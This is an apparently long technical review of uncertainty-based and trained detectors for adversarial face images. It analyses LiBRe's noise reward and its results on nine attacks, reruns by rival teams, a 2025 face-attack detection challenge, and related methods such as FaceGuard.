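On DeepFakes, the ensemble's AP fell from 0.864 to 0.504. Both tests used the same number of clean photographs and apparently the same fakes, so the fall must come from clean profile views with high uncertainty. The theory predicts such false alarms for poses the network has not learned to handle. A door-entry system using a detector like this would disproportionately refuse people who had turned their heads.

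### How good a score of 0.998 is

Very different rankings can have the same AP, as the hypothetical detectors A and B do. MC dropout's 0.965 on LFW could come from a ranking in which about 92% of the attacks are above every clean photograph, or from one in which all the attacks share a top group with 1.8% of the clean ones. In the second case, if one in 1,000 photographs were an attack, flagging the whole group would give a precision of only about 5%.

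Even the regularised Gaussian's average precision of 0.998 on LFW is compatible with a top-ranked group that contains 0.1% of the clean photographs. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, half the alarms from that group would be false. Deng and colleagues do not report the hit rates at fixed false-alarm rates that would show which arrangement the detectors produced.

### What the face attack was trying to do

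Deng and colleagues describe the attack as targeting the averaged class probabilities. This is clear for CIFAR-10, where every image has a true class that the attack can make less likely, but a stranger's face has no true class among the training identities. The attack on faces might have lowered the probability of whichever identity was initially most probable, or moved the embedding away from that of another photograph of the same person. The inferred share of one third suggests that the team attacked the same-person pairs, which fits the second possibility.

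Whether the attack targeted the embedding or the class probabilities matters most for MC dropout. If it targeted the embedding, its gradient did not pass through the dropout layer, the only random part of the network. MC dropout would then have faced an easier test than on CIFAR-10, where the gradient passed through the random units. An attack on the class probabilities would have been a fairer comparison.

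If the attack did push photographs away from their partners, the results concern evasion, and impersonation may be harder to detect. The results also do not separate photographs that lost their match from those the attack failed to change enough. They cover only one attack, at one fairly large budget. Smaller changes would resemble the training noise less, and an attack that stopped earlier would leave the network less confident.

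The most useful missing test of the regularised networks is a comparison between adversarial images and images with harmless noise. These networks learned to be uncertain about random pixel changes, possibly as small as 4/255, and a phone camera in a dim room can produce grain of that size. Smith and Gal added noise to some of the clean photographs in their cats-and-dogs test for this reason. The clean faces here were unaltered photographs from the standard test sets, so a detector could score an AP close to 1 and still reject many genuine users in poor light.

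## The face-recognition experiment across nine attacks

A detector that ranks PGD images well may still miss other attacks. In *LiBRe*, Deng and colleagues attacked face networks in nine ways and scored the detectors by ROC-AUC. They measured uncertainty by feature variance instead of mutual information.

### Twenty copies of the last block

LiBRe starts from an ordinary trained network, with 20 copies of its last block and a single set of earlier layers. Deng and colleagues fine-tune it by repeating four steps on each batch of training images:

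1. Assign each image at random to one copy, and compute the probability that this copy gives to the correct label.
2. Make a noisy version of each image by changing every pixel value by a random amount between $-\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$.
3. Pass each noisy image through two randomly chosen copies, and compute the squared distance between the resulting features.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to raise both the probability from step 1 and the distance from step 3.

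In symbols, the fine-tuning maximises $\mathcal L+\alpha\mathcal R$, where

$$\mathcal L=\frac1{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\log p\big(y_i\mid x_i;w_0,w^{(c_i)}\big),\qquad \mathcal R=\frac1{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\min\Big(\big\lVert\tilde z_i^{(a_i)}-\tilde z_i^{(b_i)}\big\rVert_2^2,\ \gamma\Big).$$

Here $w_0$ stands for the shared weights and $w^{(c_i)}$ for the copy assigned to image $i$. The features of the noisy image under the two chosen copies are $\tilde z_i^{(a_i)}$ and $\tilde z_i^{(b_i)}$. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the noise reward counts, and $\gamma$ caps it. The optimiser also applies weight decay, at a twentieth of the usual strength for each copy.

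The copies start out identical, so the squared distance between their features and its gradient are both zero, and the noise reward cannot separate them on its own. Step 1 must first make them differ by training them on different images, after which the noise reward can widen the differences.

With two samples, feature variance is half the squared distance, so the ImageNet cap of $\gamma=0.5$ stops the reward at a feature variance of 0.25. Deng and colleagues chose this cap, however, because clean images usually had a feature variance below 0.5. Under the published formula, training may therefore stop rewarding a noisy image while its uncertainty is still in the range of clean images. Squared distances have no upper limit, so this cap can take effect, whereas the cap in the earlier mutual-information experiment may never have done so.

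LiBRe runs fast because only the last block has copies. The software repeats the features from the shared layers 20 times and processes all the copies in one grouped operation. On one graphics card, Deng and colleagues found that LiBRe took 0.061 seconds to process a batch of 32 ImageNet photographs, compared with 0.035 for the ordinary network. MC dropout and a Gaussian over all the weights both repeat the whole network 20 times. One took 13 times as long as LiBRe, and the other took 35 times as long. LiBRe increases memory use more than running time. The final block of their ImageNet network has about 4.5 million weights, so 20 copies would increase the whole network from roughly 26 million weights to 110 million.

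### Nine ways to break a match

For the face test, the team used IResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on the CASIA-WebFace photographs. They prepared one version each with the softmax, CosFace and ArcFace losses. Fine-tuning lasted four epochs, with $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=100$ and training noise between 16/255 and 32/255. They tuned the most important settings on held-out data but did not say whether those data included attacked faces.

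All nine attacks had a budget of 16/255, and those with several steps took 20 steps of 1/255:

- FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method (BIM) and the momentum iterative method (MIM) work as in the earlier experiments.
- The translation-invariant method (TIM) smooths the gradient over neighbouring pixels.
- The diverse-inputs method (DIM) often transforms the image at random before computing the gradient.
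- The $\ell_2$ versions of FGSM, BIM and PGD limit the root-mean-square change over the whole image instead of the change at each pixel.

In the appendix to *LiBRe*, Deng, Yang and colleagues report that they took every pair of photographs showing the same person and altered one photograph to push its features away from those of the other. For LiBRe, they first averaged the features over the copies. Because every pair showed the same person, the experiment tests only evasion, and the results may not carry over to impersonation.

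The appendix mentions altering only one photograph per pair. If the team compared the altered photographs with all the clean ones, one fifth of the LFW images were adversarial. The scores in the mutual-information experiment fit a share of one third better, which makes the one-fifth estimate less secure if the team prepared its attacks the same way in both experiments. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the share of adversarial images.

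### Near-perfect and reversed rankings

Deng and colleagues compared LiBRe with two other Bayesian methods, MC dropout and the last-layer Gaussian, both trained without the noise reward. The last-layer Gaussian gives each weight in the last few layers an independent bell curve. All three methods used feature variance as the score. The table gives ROC-AUC, averaged over the face verification sets, for the softmax, CosFace and ArcFace networks in that order.

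| Attack | MC dropout | Last-layer Gaussian | LiBRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.866, 0.889, 0.794 | 0.155, 0.001, 0.001 | 1.000, 1.000, 1.000 |
| DIM | 0.910, 0.850, 0.746 | 0.025, 0.000, 0.000 | 1.000, 1.000, 1.000 |
| FGSM, $\ell_2$ | 0.860, 0.825, 0.660 | 0.659, 0.014, 0.002 | 1.000, 0.999, 0.999 |
| PGD | 1.000, 1.000, 1.000 | 0.992, 0.998, 0.990 | 0.999, 0.998, 1.000 |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 1.000, 1.000, 1.000 | 0.996, 0.999, 0.994 | 0.999, 1.000, 1.000 |
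| BIM, MIM, TIM and BIM, $\ell_2$ | 1.000 on all | 1.000 on all | 0.998 to 1.000 |

LiBRe's lowest average precision across the nine attacks was 0.998. MC dropout did at least as well on six of them without any noise training. LiBRe scored higher only on FGSM, DIM and the $\ell_2$ version of FGSM.

The last-layer Gaussian scores near zero on some attacks because it gives their images lower uncertainty than clean images. Flagging images with low uncertainty would catch those attacks but miss nearly every BIM image, because the same networks score 1.000 on BIM.

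The study reports no average precision (AP). A completely reversed ranking would have an AP of about 0.107 if a fifth of the images were adversarial and 0.189 if a third were.

A detector with an ROC-AUC of 0.998 can still raise many false alarms, as can one with an AP of 0.998. Suppose its top-ranked group contains all the attacks and 0.4% of the clean photographs, in random order. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, flagging that group would give a precision of only about 20%. The averages can also include a weak result, since six sets at 1.000 and one at 0.986 average 0.998. In the mutual-information experiment, profile views were harder than frontal ones.

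The test for MC dropout was somewhat different. Because memory was limited, the team attacked its features with dropout off, then measured uncertainty over 20 passes with dropout on. The attack therefore had no direct access to the randomness behind the score. This may have helped MC dropout on the multi-step attacks, but it makes the method's weaker results on FGSM and DIM more revealing.

Fine-tuning had little effect on recognition. Across three losses and seven sets of photograph pairs, LiBRe's accuracy differed from the ordinary network's by at most 0.34 percentage points. The ArcFace version, for example, went from 99.33% to 99.43% on LFW and from 95.87% to 95.73% on CFP-FP. An accuracy of 93% measured on 6,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.33 points, so these differences are too small to show that LiBRe improves or harms recognition. The accuracy figures do not account for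 genuine users whom the detector would refuse.

### Feature variance may measure how large the features are

The same Bayesian network can detect BIM perfectly and rank FGSM backwards. Simple algebra suggests a reason. Suppose the last layer multiplies its input features $h$ by a weight matrix with $m$ rows, and each weight varies independently with standard deviation $s$. The expected feature variance is then

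$$\mathbb E[U]=m\,s^2\,\lVert h\rVert_2^2 .$$

Apart from constants, this is just the squared size of the incoming features. Dropout gives a similar result. Switching off each unit with probability $p$, and scaling up the rest to compensate, produces a variance of

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j h_j^2\,\lVert w_j\rVert_2^2,$$

where $w_j$ holds the weights leaving unit $j$. Large features again produce high uncertainty, whether or not the image is unfamiliar.

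A many-step attack may drive some of the network's features to unusually large values, while a single FGSM step may act more like noise and weaken the patterns the network responds to. If so, the Gaussian's uncertainty would rise under the many-step attack and fall under FGSM. Deng and colleagues do not report feature sizes, so this explanation is a conjecture, but their ImageNet results fit it in two ways.

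One is the result for attacks computed on a different network. MC dropout's ROC-AUC was 1.000 when PGD used the gradient of the network under test, and 0.660 when the gradient came from another, larger network. For MIM, it fell from 1.000 to 0.723. One might expect more disagreement when the attacker cannot optimise against the detector's own weights, but the opposite happened. An attack computed elsewhere would be less likely to drive this particular network's features to extremes. (Some of the transferred attacks may also have failed to fool the network, since the study gives no success rates.)

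The other is that scoring the same dropout network by softmax variance lowers its ROC-AUC against PGD from 1.000 to 0.049 but raises it against FGSM from 0.607 to 0.759. Larger features tend to produce more extreme class probabilities, and probabilities close to 0 or 1 vary little between passes. Large features could therefore explain both the high feature variance and the low softmax variance on PGD images.

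### What the ablations isolate

The team tested the parts of LiBRe separately on ImageNet, with training noise ranging from 8/255 to 32/255. They blurred the noise for about 3% of images to add smoother patterns. The Carlini–Wagner attack in the table uses the original Carlini–Wagner loss but takes steps the same way as BIM.

| Method | Noise reward | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner | PGD | DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
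| MC dropout | No | 0.607 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.628 |
| Last-layer Gaussian | No | 0.029 | 0.738 | 0.943 | 0.021 |
| Last-layer Gaussian | Yes | 0.990 | 0.921 | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Gaussian over all weights | No | 0.102 | 0.780 | 0.992 | 0.298 |
| Gaussian over all weights | Yes | 0.986 | 0.943 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| LiBRe | Yes | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| LiBRe, one copy per batch | Yes | 0.433 | 0.820 | 0.887 | 0.247 |
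| LiBRe, scored by softmax variance | Yes | 0.708 | 0.107 | 0.361 | 0.650 |

The noise reward has by far the largest effect on FGSM and DIM. On FGSM, it raises the last-layer Gaussian's score from 0.029, which is almost perfectly reversed detection, to 0.990. Replacing the Gaussian with LiBRe's 20 copies adds only another 0.010. The copies matter more on the Carlini–Wagner attack, where the noise reward raises the score from 0.738 to 0.921 and the copies raise it to 0.985.

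Noise training does not guarantee a good detector, because the result also depends on how the copies are trained. In one variant, Deng and colleagues kept the noise reward but assigned a whole batch of images to a single copy at each step instead of assigning every image separately. The ROC-AUC fell to 0.433 on FGSM and 0.247 on DIM. They attribute the drop to noisy gradients in the shared layers, which have to adapt to a different copy at every step.

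The table does not include LiBRe's own ensemble without the noise reward, so it does not show whether 20 varied copies can detect FGSM and DIM faces without that reward. In the mutual-information experiment, a different ensemble without noise training detected PGD faces fairly well, but that team did not test it on FGSM or DIM faces.

### A posterior or a noise detector

Deng and colleagues present LiBRe as a Bayesian detector with a correction, the noise reward. They view adversarial images as a special kind of unfamiliar data and use the posterior to measure uncertainty about them. They concede that the noise reward moves the result slightly away from the true posterior. In their slides, they call it "necessary" because attacks can easily defeat the uncertainty score without it.

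A less Bayesian description fits the method at least as well. In the one-layer model above, let $W_a$ and $W_b$ be the weights of two copies. Half the squared distance between their features, averaged over all pairs of copies, gives the score

$$U=h^{\mathsf T}Mh,\qquad M=\tfrac12\,\underset{a\neq b}{\operatorname{mean}}\,(W_a-W_b)^{\mathsf T}(W_a-W_b).$$

The noise reward trains $M$ to give high values for the features of noisy images, so the score is a learned noise detector whose parameters are the differences between copies. No term in the objective directly rewards low values on clean images, although every copy has to classify them correctly.

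The team justifies the training noise by saying that uniformly perturbed images "encompass all kinds of adversarial examples". This is true in the sense that random noise could in principle produce any change within the budget, but in practice it would never produce an attack pattern. For a 112 by 112 colour photograph, the cosine between a random noise pattern and a given attack pattern is typically about 0.005, so the training noise contains nothing resembling the attacker's direction. The noise and many attacks do both make fine-grained pixel changes of similar size. Uniform noise with a limit between 16/255 and 32/255 has a root-mean-square size of 9 to 18 brightness levels, and FGSM changes nearly every pixel by 16. The face test therefore closely matched the strength of the attacks to that of the training noise.

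FGSM changes can be hard to detect from an ordinary network's features. Two detectors trained on attacked ImageNet photographs used statistics of those features, with a separate version of each trained for every attack, but their average precision was only 0.639 and 0.846 on FGSM, and 0.624 and 0.762 on DIM. LiBRe scored 1.000 on both attacks. Ordinary training encourages a classifier to ignore pixel noise, while LiBRe trains the network to respond to it.

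A face detector with no posterior further supports the noise reading. In *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023) trained a single network, without any attacked faces, to tell real faces from copies altered with random noise and patches of colour. On LFW, its ROC-AUC was between 0.997 and 1.000 against eight gradient-based attacks, including FGSM, PGD, DIM and TIM, at a budget of only 5/255. Near-perfect detection of such attacks therefore doesn't require a distribution over weights.

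In their ablation on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution portraits, a network trained only with independent noise at each pixel scored 0.996 on FGSM but 0.645 on TIM, whose changes are smoother. A network trained with blocks of identical noise instead scored 0.814 on FGSM and 0.989 on TIM. LiBRe detected TIM faces almost perfectly, although the team describes blurring the noise only for ImageNet, so it may be doing more than recognising its training noise. But its success on TIM need not come from the noise reward, because MC dropout and the last-layer Gaussian scored 1.000 on TIM without it.

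The softmax-variance result weakens the Bayesian account further. If the copies were plausible networks that disagreed about what an image shows, some of that disagreement should reach their class probabilities. On PGD and Carlini–Wagner images, however, LiBRe's softmax variance was usually lower than on clean ones. Deng and colleagues reply that the conversion to class probabilities discards information that matters for uncertainty. This is reasonable, because very confident predictions can hide large differences in the features. But it also means that the copies can agree on a wrong answer while their features differ, which is not the kind of disagreement the theory describes.

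The noise reward therefore appears to be the main reason the detector works on FGSM, DIM and the $\ell_2$ version of FGSM. On the other six face attacks, feature variance was enough without the reward, perhaps because it tracks the size of the features. The form of the posterior makes a smaller difference, which is clearest in the Carlini–Wagner results.

As in the mutual-information experiment, the clean faces were unaltered photographs. Adding harmless camera noise to some of them would help show whether the detector responds to attacks or only to noise, since a pure noise detector would flag the noisy faces about as often as the attacked ones.

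### Weaker attacks and reruns by other teams

If LiBRe depends on noise of a particular strength, it should do worse against smaller changes. In *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested it against attacks limited to 4/255 on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. According to the paper's supplement, they fine-tuned a network with the original LiBRe code and kept its settings. If those settings included the training noise, the weakest training noise had a root-mean-square size of 4.6 brightness levels, and no attack could exceed 4.

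| Attack | Original test, ImageNet, 16/255 | Rerun, ImageNet100, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.994 | 0.955 |
| BIM | 0.984 | 0.926 |
| DIM | 1.000 | 0.924 |
| MIM | 0.996 | 0.873 |

LiBRe still worked in the rerun, but much less well. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an ROC-AUC of 0.873 would catch only about 24% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one with 0.955 would catch about 53%. Besides the budget, the two columns differ because the rerun used fewer classes, ten larger steps and an attacker with no knowledge of the detector. That lack of knowledge should not by itself worsen LiBRe's results, because LiBRe scored at least 0.982 in the original test on attacks computed on another network.

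Detectors trained explicitly on noise or attacks also have trouble with perturbations smaller than those they were trained on. *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* reports that a network trained on FGSM faces at 10/255 detected every FGSM face at 10/255, 66.2% at 5/255 and only 0.8% at 3/255. A network trained at 3/255 detected at least 99.7% of faces at 5/255 and above. LiBRe's ROC-AUC declines far less at 4/255, but ROC-AUC can stay high even when a fixed threshold misses most attacks. Lowering the training noise is an obvious remedy, but it might also make the network more likely to flag ordinary camera grain.

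LiBRe did even worse in two reruns on small photographs. In *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System*, Long, Lin and Yang (2024) obtained ROC-AUCs of roughly 0.53 to 0.92 for LiBRe on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, depending on the attack. In *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025), LiBRe's detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 was above 90% for the attack it detected best and below 60% for the one it detected worst. Most of the attacks had a budget of 8/255. Guessing would be right half the time if clean and attacked images were equally common.

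All three reruns come from teams proposing rival detectors, who had less reason than LiBRe's inventors to tune it carefully. The original team adjusted the cap, the weight of the noise reward and the training noise between ImageNet and faces, so settings carried over to much smaller pictures may work poorly. Even so, the reruns make it unsafe to assume that the face scores of 0.998 and above would hold for weaker attacks. None of the nine face attacks was designed to keep the uncertainty low, and most attacks designed to do so on ImageNet got past LiBRe.

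## Other detectors of adversarial faces and the 2025 shared test

LiBRe's scores varied a good deal depending on which team ran it. A fairer comparison needs a test set that none of the competing teams controls. A biometrics conference provided one in 2025, and *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. None of the detectors it describes uses Bayesian uncertainty, so we can't use the results to compare uncertainty scores with the alternatives. They do show the current performance of trained detectors on faces and how much the detectors' usefulness depends on the threshold.

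### Ten attacks for training and four for the test

In the detection track, teams had to label each photograph as clean or adversarial. The organisers gave them photographs from LFW and from CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity pictures, along with copies altered by ten attacks. Four of the attacks, BIM, MIM, DIM and TIM, also appear in the LiBRe experiment. The Carlini–Wagner attack and an older method, L-BFGS, search for a very small change that fools the model. DeepFool steps towards the nearest decision boundary, JSMA alters a few influential pixels, and an evolutionary attack needs no gradient. The tenth, PI-FGSM, concentrates its changes in patches.

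The organisers computed the attacks on a public ArcFace network, which served as a substitute for the systems under test. The test is therefore black-box, and nobody optimised images against the detectors.

The private test set contained good-quality photographs similar to those on visa applications. Its four attacks were PI-FGSM, SI-FGSM (which combines gradients from several scaled copies of the image), grid occlusion and changes to the most significant bits of pixel values. Grid occlusion draws black lines across the face. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit pixel value changes it by 128 brightness levels, eight times the 16/255 budget in the uncertainty experiments. These last two attacks are plainly visible and don't use gradients, so they resemble deliberate image damage more than typical adversarial examples.

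Tremoço and colleagues call the test attacks unseen, but they also list PI-FGSM among the training attacks. Elsewhere they count three unseen attacks, which matches the two lists. The overlap may matter a lot, because the private set had 44,000 evasion attacks made with all four methods and 220,000 impersonation attacks made with only PI-FGSM and SI-FGSM. If the methods had equal shares of each type, PI-FGSM produced 121,000 of the 264,000 attacks, or 46%.

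### The results and the ranking rule

The organisers report errors under names taken from an international standard for presentation attacks, in which someone holds a picture or a mask up to the camera. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of adversarial images that the detector misses, or 1 minus recall. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of clean images that it flags, which is the false-alarm rate. They also computed ROC-AUC and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

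$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Each entry received a rank from 1 to 5 on each of the four measures, and the lowest sum of ranks won.

| Entry | APCER (missed attacks) | BPCER (false alarms) | F1 | ROC-AUC | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% | 0.967 | 0.9995 | 7 |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% | 0.860 | 0.9992 | 12 |
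| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 0.950 | 0.9888 | 12 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 0.871 | 0.9967 | 13 |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.4661 | 16 |

SaeidUCC's detector labelled every image clean, so it raised no false alarms and ranked first on that measure. This did not affect who won, but a rule that adds up ranks can reward a detector that never flags an image.

BioLab's two entries have almost the same ROC-AUC, but one flags about five times as many genuine users as the other. They share an architecture and differ in training length and threshold. The teams had to choose their thresholds without seeing the test photographs, as designers of real gates often do. A false-alarm rate of 17% would make a gate unusable, even if its detector ranked the images well.

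### One attack in 1,000 photographs

The F1 scores depend on how common the attacks were. The error rates imply that about 34% of the images in the detection test were adversarial. Counting both photographs in every clean and attacked pair would give 35%. The share is presumably far lower at a real gate, and the prevalence formula gives the expected precision there.

If 100 of 100,000 photographs were attacks, BioLab-0 would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 3,470 clean photographs. Team-Roma would catch 91 and flag about 430 clean ones.

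| Entry | F1 in the challenge | Precision at 1 in 1,000 | F1 at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.967 | 2.8% | 0.054 |
| BioLab-1 | 0.860 | 0.6% | 0.012 |
| Team-Roma | 0.950 | 17.5% | 0.294 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.871 | 0.7% | 0.013 |

Team-Roma now has a much higher F1 than the winner. About one in six of Team-Roma's alarms would be a real attack, compared with one in 36 for BioLab-0.

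The reversal comes from the thresholds, though, and BioLab-0 probably still has the better ranking for this purpose. If its threshold were strict enough to flag only 0.43% of clean photographs, as Team-Roma's does, and it then missed a share $m$ of the attacks, it would miss at least that share at every stricter threshold. This would lower its ROC-AUC by at least $0.0043m$. Its ROC-AUC is only 0.0005 below 1, so $m$ can be at most about 12%, or 13% allowing for rounding.

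The true figure is probably much lower. If the scores of clean and adversarial images follow two bell curves of equal width, an ROC-AUC of 0.9995 implies that BioLab-0 would miss about 2% of attacks at that threshold. Under the same assumption, it would miss 0.23% at the threshold BioLab chose, close to the published 0.19%. If one image in 1,000 is an attack and 2% of attacks are missed, F1 would be about 0.31, slightly above Team-Roma's, but precision would be about 19%, meaning about four in five alarms would be false.

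### The black grid

Every detector had trouble with grid occlusion. The BioLab and Polish Samurai entries had ROC-AUC scores above 0.93 on it, and Team-Roma's score was 0.773. The best detectors scored close to 1 on most of the gradient-based and bit-changing attacks.

Tremoço and colleagues say that this weakness explains Team-Roma's high share of missed attacks. It can explain only part of it. If the same clean photographs serve for every attack, the overall ROC-AUC is the average of the scores on the separate attacks, weighted by how many images each contributed. Even if Team-Roma's detector was perfect on the other three attacks, the share of grid images among the attacks could have been no more than

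$$\frac{1-0.9888}{1-0.773}\approx 4.9\%.$$

If the evasion attacks were split equally, it would be 4.2%. The detector missed 8.7% of all attacks, so attacks other than the grid must account for at least 3.8 percentage points of that.

The same arithmetic shows that a serious weakness can have little effect on an overall score. If the four attacks had counted equally, Team-Roma's ROC-AUC would have been at most 0.943. The averages for LiBRe's face tests don't have this problem across attacks, because Deng and colleagues report a separate score for each attack.

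Some of the missed attacks would have done no harm. In a second track, teams built face recognisers meant to keep working on altered photographs, and Team-Roma won with a network that blurs each photograph before processing it. Against that system, 6% of the SI-FGSM impersonations and 20% of the PI-FGSM ones succeeded, compared with 71% of evasions by black grid and 82% of evasions by altered bits. APCER counts every missed attack equally, whether or not it would have succeeded, and five sixths of the attacks were impersonations.

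### How the best entries work

BioLab's detector, PerturbationNet, is a small convolutional network. It uses small filters, some of which sample pixels at intervals, to pick up fine-grained traces of an attack. BioLab trained it to identify the attack, with one class for each of the ten training attacks. To decide whether an image is adversarial, the network adds up the scores of the attack classes. Tremoço and colleagues think this is partly why it did well on new attacks.

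Team-Roma used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, and gave it several versions of each photograph at once. Some were JPEG-compressed at different strengths, and others were converted to greyscale or put through simple shape-based filters. Compression discards fine detail, so giving the network the photograph before and after compression may make it easier to detect detail that does not belong there. The organisers suggest that the extra versions helped the network learn what a clean image looks like, which would fit its low false-alarm rate.

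Tremoço and colleagues do not describe how the Polish Samurai and SaeidUCC detectors work. The two designs they do describe were both trained on attacked images, which a pure uncertainty score does not need. BioLab's network still recognised SI-FGSM and altered bits without having trained on either, so it was not limited to the attacks in its training data.

BioLab's 0.9995 is not directly comparable with LiBRe's face scores of 0.998 and above, because the two tests have little in common. The attacks on LiBRe used gradients from the network under test and included no grids or altered bits, and the photographs were different. A direct comparison would be easy to arrange, since the organisers have released their training data and the software that generates the attacks. Running LiBRe or a deep ensemble on those images would show whether a detector trained without attacks can match a network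 trained on ten attacks.

### Earlier trained detectors

Researchers were training detectors for adversarial faces well before the 2025 challenge. In *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019) measured how far a photograph's features lay from the typical features of each of 500 people at each of 16 stages of a face network. A small network then learned to tell clean photographs from attacked ones using the resulting 8,000 distances per photograph, processed either all together or stage by stage.

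Massoli and colleagues trained these detectors on attacks that change a class label, then tested them on attacks that move the features towards those of another person's photograph. The second kind is the real threat to a system that compares embeddings, and they report that the detectors also worked on these attacks. The method resembles the Bayesian detector of Li, Hsieh and colleagues, which also measures distances in hidden layers, but it uses one fixed network instead of drawing random weights.

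A year later, Deb, Liu and Jain (2020) objected in *FaceGuard* that detectors of this sort had worked only with a small, fixed set of people. They also showed that a classifier they trained to tell real faces from FGSM faces failed on PGD faces, although both attacks follow the same gradient.

FaceGuard trains three networks together, so it doesn't need a fixed list of attacks. A generator takes a real face and a list of random numbers and makes a small alteration so that the face no longer matches the original. Training rewards the generator when different random numbers give different alterations, so that it doesn't produce the same kind every time. A detector learns to distinguish altered faces from real ones, and a purifier learns to undo the alterations. In operation, the system sends a face to the purifier only if the detector flags it.

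Deb and colleagues tested FaceGuard on six evasion attacks that it had not trained on. The six were FGSM; PGD; DeepFool; AdvFaces, which changes mainly the eyes, nose and mouth; GFLM, which warps the shape of the face; and SemanticAdv, which edits visible attributes. The detector was right on 99.81% of images from LFW, 98.73% from CelebA and 99.35% from FFHQ. At a threshold that accepts one impostor in 1,000, ArcFace matched 34% of genuine pairs without purification and 77% with it.

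Accuracy counts false alarms and missed attacks together. If half the LFW images were adversarial, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.38% with an accuracy of 99.81%. At that rate, precision would be only about 21% if one photograph in 1,000 were adversarial.

Like LiBRe, FaceGuard generates the alterations it trains on. LiBRe uses random noise, which takes almost no computation to produce but isn't designed to fool a face network. FaceGuard's generator produces changes that do fool one, which requires more training but makes the examples more like real attacks.

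The two lines of work have developed largely separately. Kilany and Mahfouz list common defences for face verification, including six detectors as well as FaceGuard, and none of them relies on Bayesian uncertainty. The list also omits LiBRe, which appeared years before the survey. It is therefore better evidence of what face researchers usually consider than of which defences exist.

### Uncertainty on faces for other purposes

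Some researchers have used Bayesian uncertainty on faces without measuring how well it ranks adversarial images. Theagarajan and Bhanu (2021), in *Privacy Preserving Defense For Black Box Classifiers Against On-Line Adversarial Attacks*, build on their 2020 work on faces. They use a purifier to remove the attacker's changes, then use Bayesian uncertainty to check whether the purified image is safe to use. A live system can't use recognition accuracy for this check because nobody knows the right answer for a new photograph.

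Their work did involve adversarial faces, but it uses the uncertainty to judge an image after treatment, when most of the attacker's changes should be gone. A score that does this well may not be good at telling attacked photographs from clean ones before treatment.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Knowledge Distillation of Face Ensembles*, measure disagreement between face networks without class probabilities. Separately trained networks usually place the same person at different points in their embedding spaces, so comparing their embeddings directly would be meaningless. Xu and colleagues therefore train the first network as usual and make every later network use the first one's reference point for each training identity.

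Each network $i$ then gives a direction $\mu_i$ for the face and a confidence $\kappa_i$, which together define a distribution $p_i$ over possible embeddings. With $n$ networks, the epistemic uncertainty is

$$E(x)=H\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\Big)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i).$$

This is also mutual information, but computed over positions in the embedding instead of classes. It is arguably the most natural version for open-set faces because it doesn't depend on the training identities or on who is in the gallery.

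Xu and colleagues compared real faces with random noise, cartoon faces, and parts of pictures that face-detection software had mistaken for faces. Epistemic uncertainty was clearly lower on the real faces. They show this in a chart, call it qualitative and give no ROC-AUC. They did not test any adversarial images, and a cartoon is much further from a photograph than an image whose pixels have changed by 6%.

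Their ensemble also produces an overall confidence, which they treat as a measure of image quality:

$$\bar\kappa=\frac1n\Big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa_i\mu_i\Big\rVert_2 .$$

Disagreement lowers this number as well. If every network has the same confidence $\kappa$, and $U$ is the feature variance of their directions, then

$$\bar\kappa=\kappa\sqrt{1-\frac{n-1}{n}\,U}.$$

For the three toy embeddings at (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), whose feature variance is about 0.37, the overall confidence is 13% lower than each network's. An attack that made the networks disagree could therefore give a sharp photograph a low quality score. The low score would help the system reject the photograph, but the operator might mistake the attack for a camera problem.

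Weighting the networks by confidence improved recognition. On IJB-C, a difficult collection of photographs and video frames, a single network accepted 91.0% of genuine pairs at a threshold that lets through one impostor in 100,000. Plain averaging raised this to 92.7% and weighted averaging to 93.5%. Running several networks is slow, so Xu and colleagues also trained one small network to imitate the ensemble's direction and overall confidence. The small network produces only one distribution per photograph, so it can't measure disagreement, which is the part of the method most relevant to attacks.

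MC dropout has also been used in face search. In *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)*, Siddiqui and Rafi (2026) return a list of possible matches whose length depends on the uncertainty, from short for a clear photograph to long for a doubtful one. They estimate uncertainty with either MC dropout or a network trained to predict its own spread.

To set the length, they multiply the uncertainty by a constant, which they choose using $n$ photographs whose correct matches they know. The constant has to satisfy

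$$\hat\rho+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\le\alpha,$$

where $\hat\rho$ is the share of these photographs whose list lacks a correct match, $\alpha$ is the risk the user will accept, and $1-\delta$ is the confidence required. With 1,000 photographs and 90% confidence, the square root is about 0.034. A user who accepts a 5% risk therefore needs lists that fail on at most 1.6% of the known photographs.

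On stills from Indian films, a 5% risk required lists of about 10 images with the best networks, which had learned their features by self-supervision, and about 30 with an older ResNet-50. On surveillance photographs, some with faces only 28 pixels across, the lists grew to 227 and 409 images.

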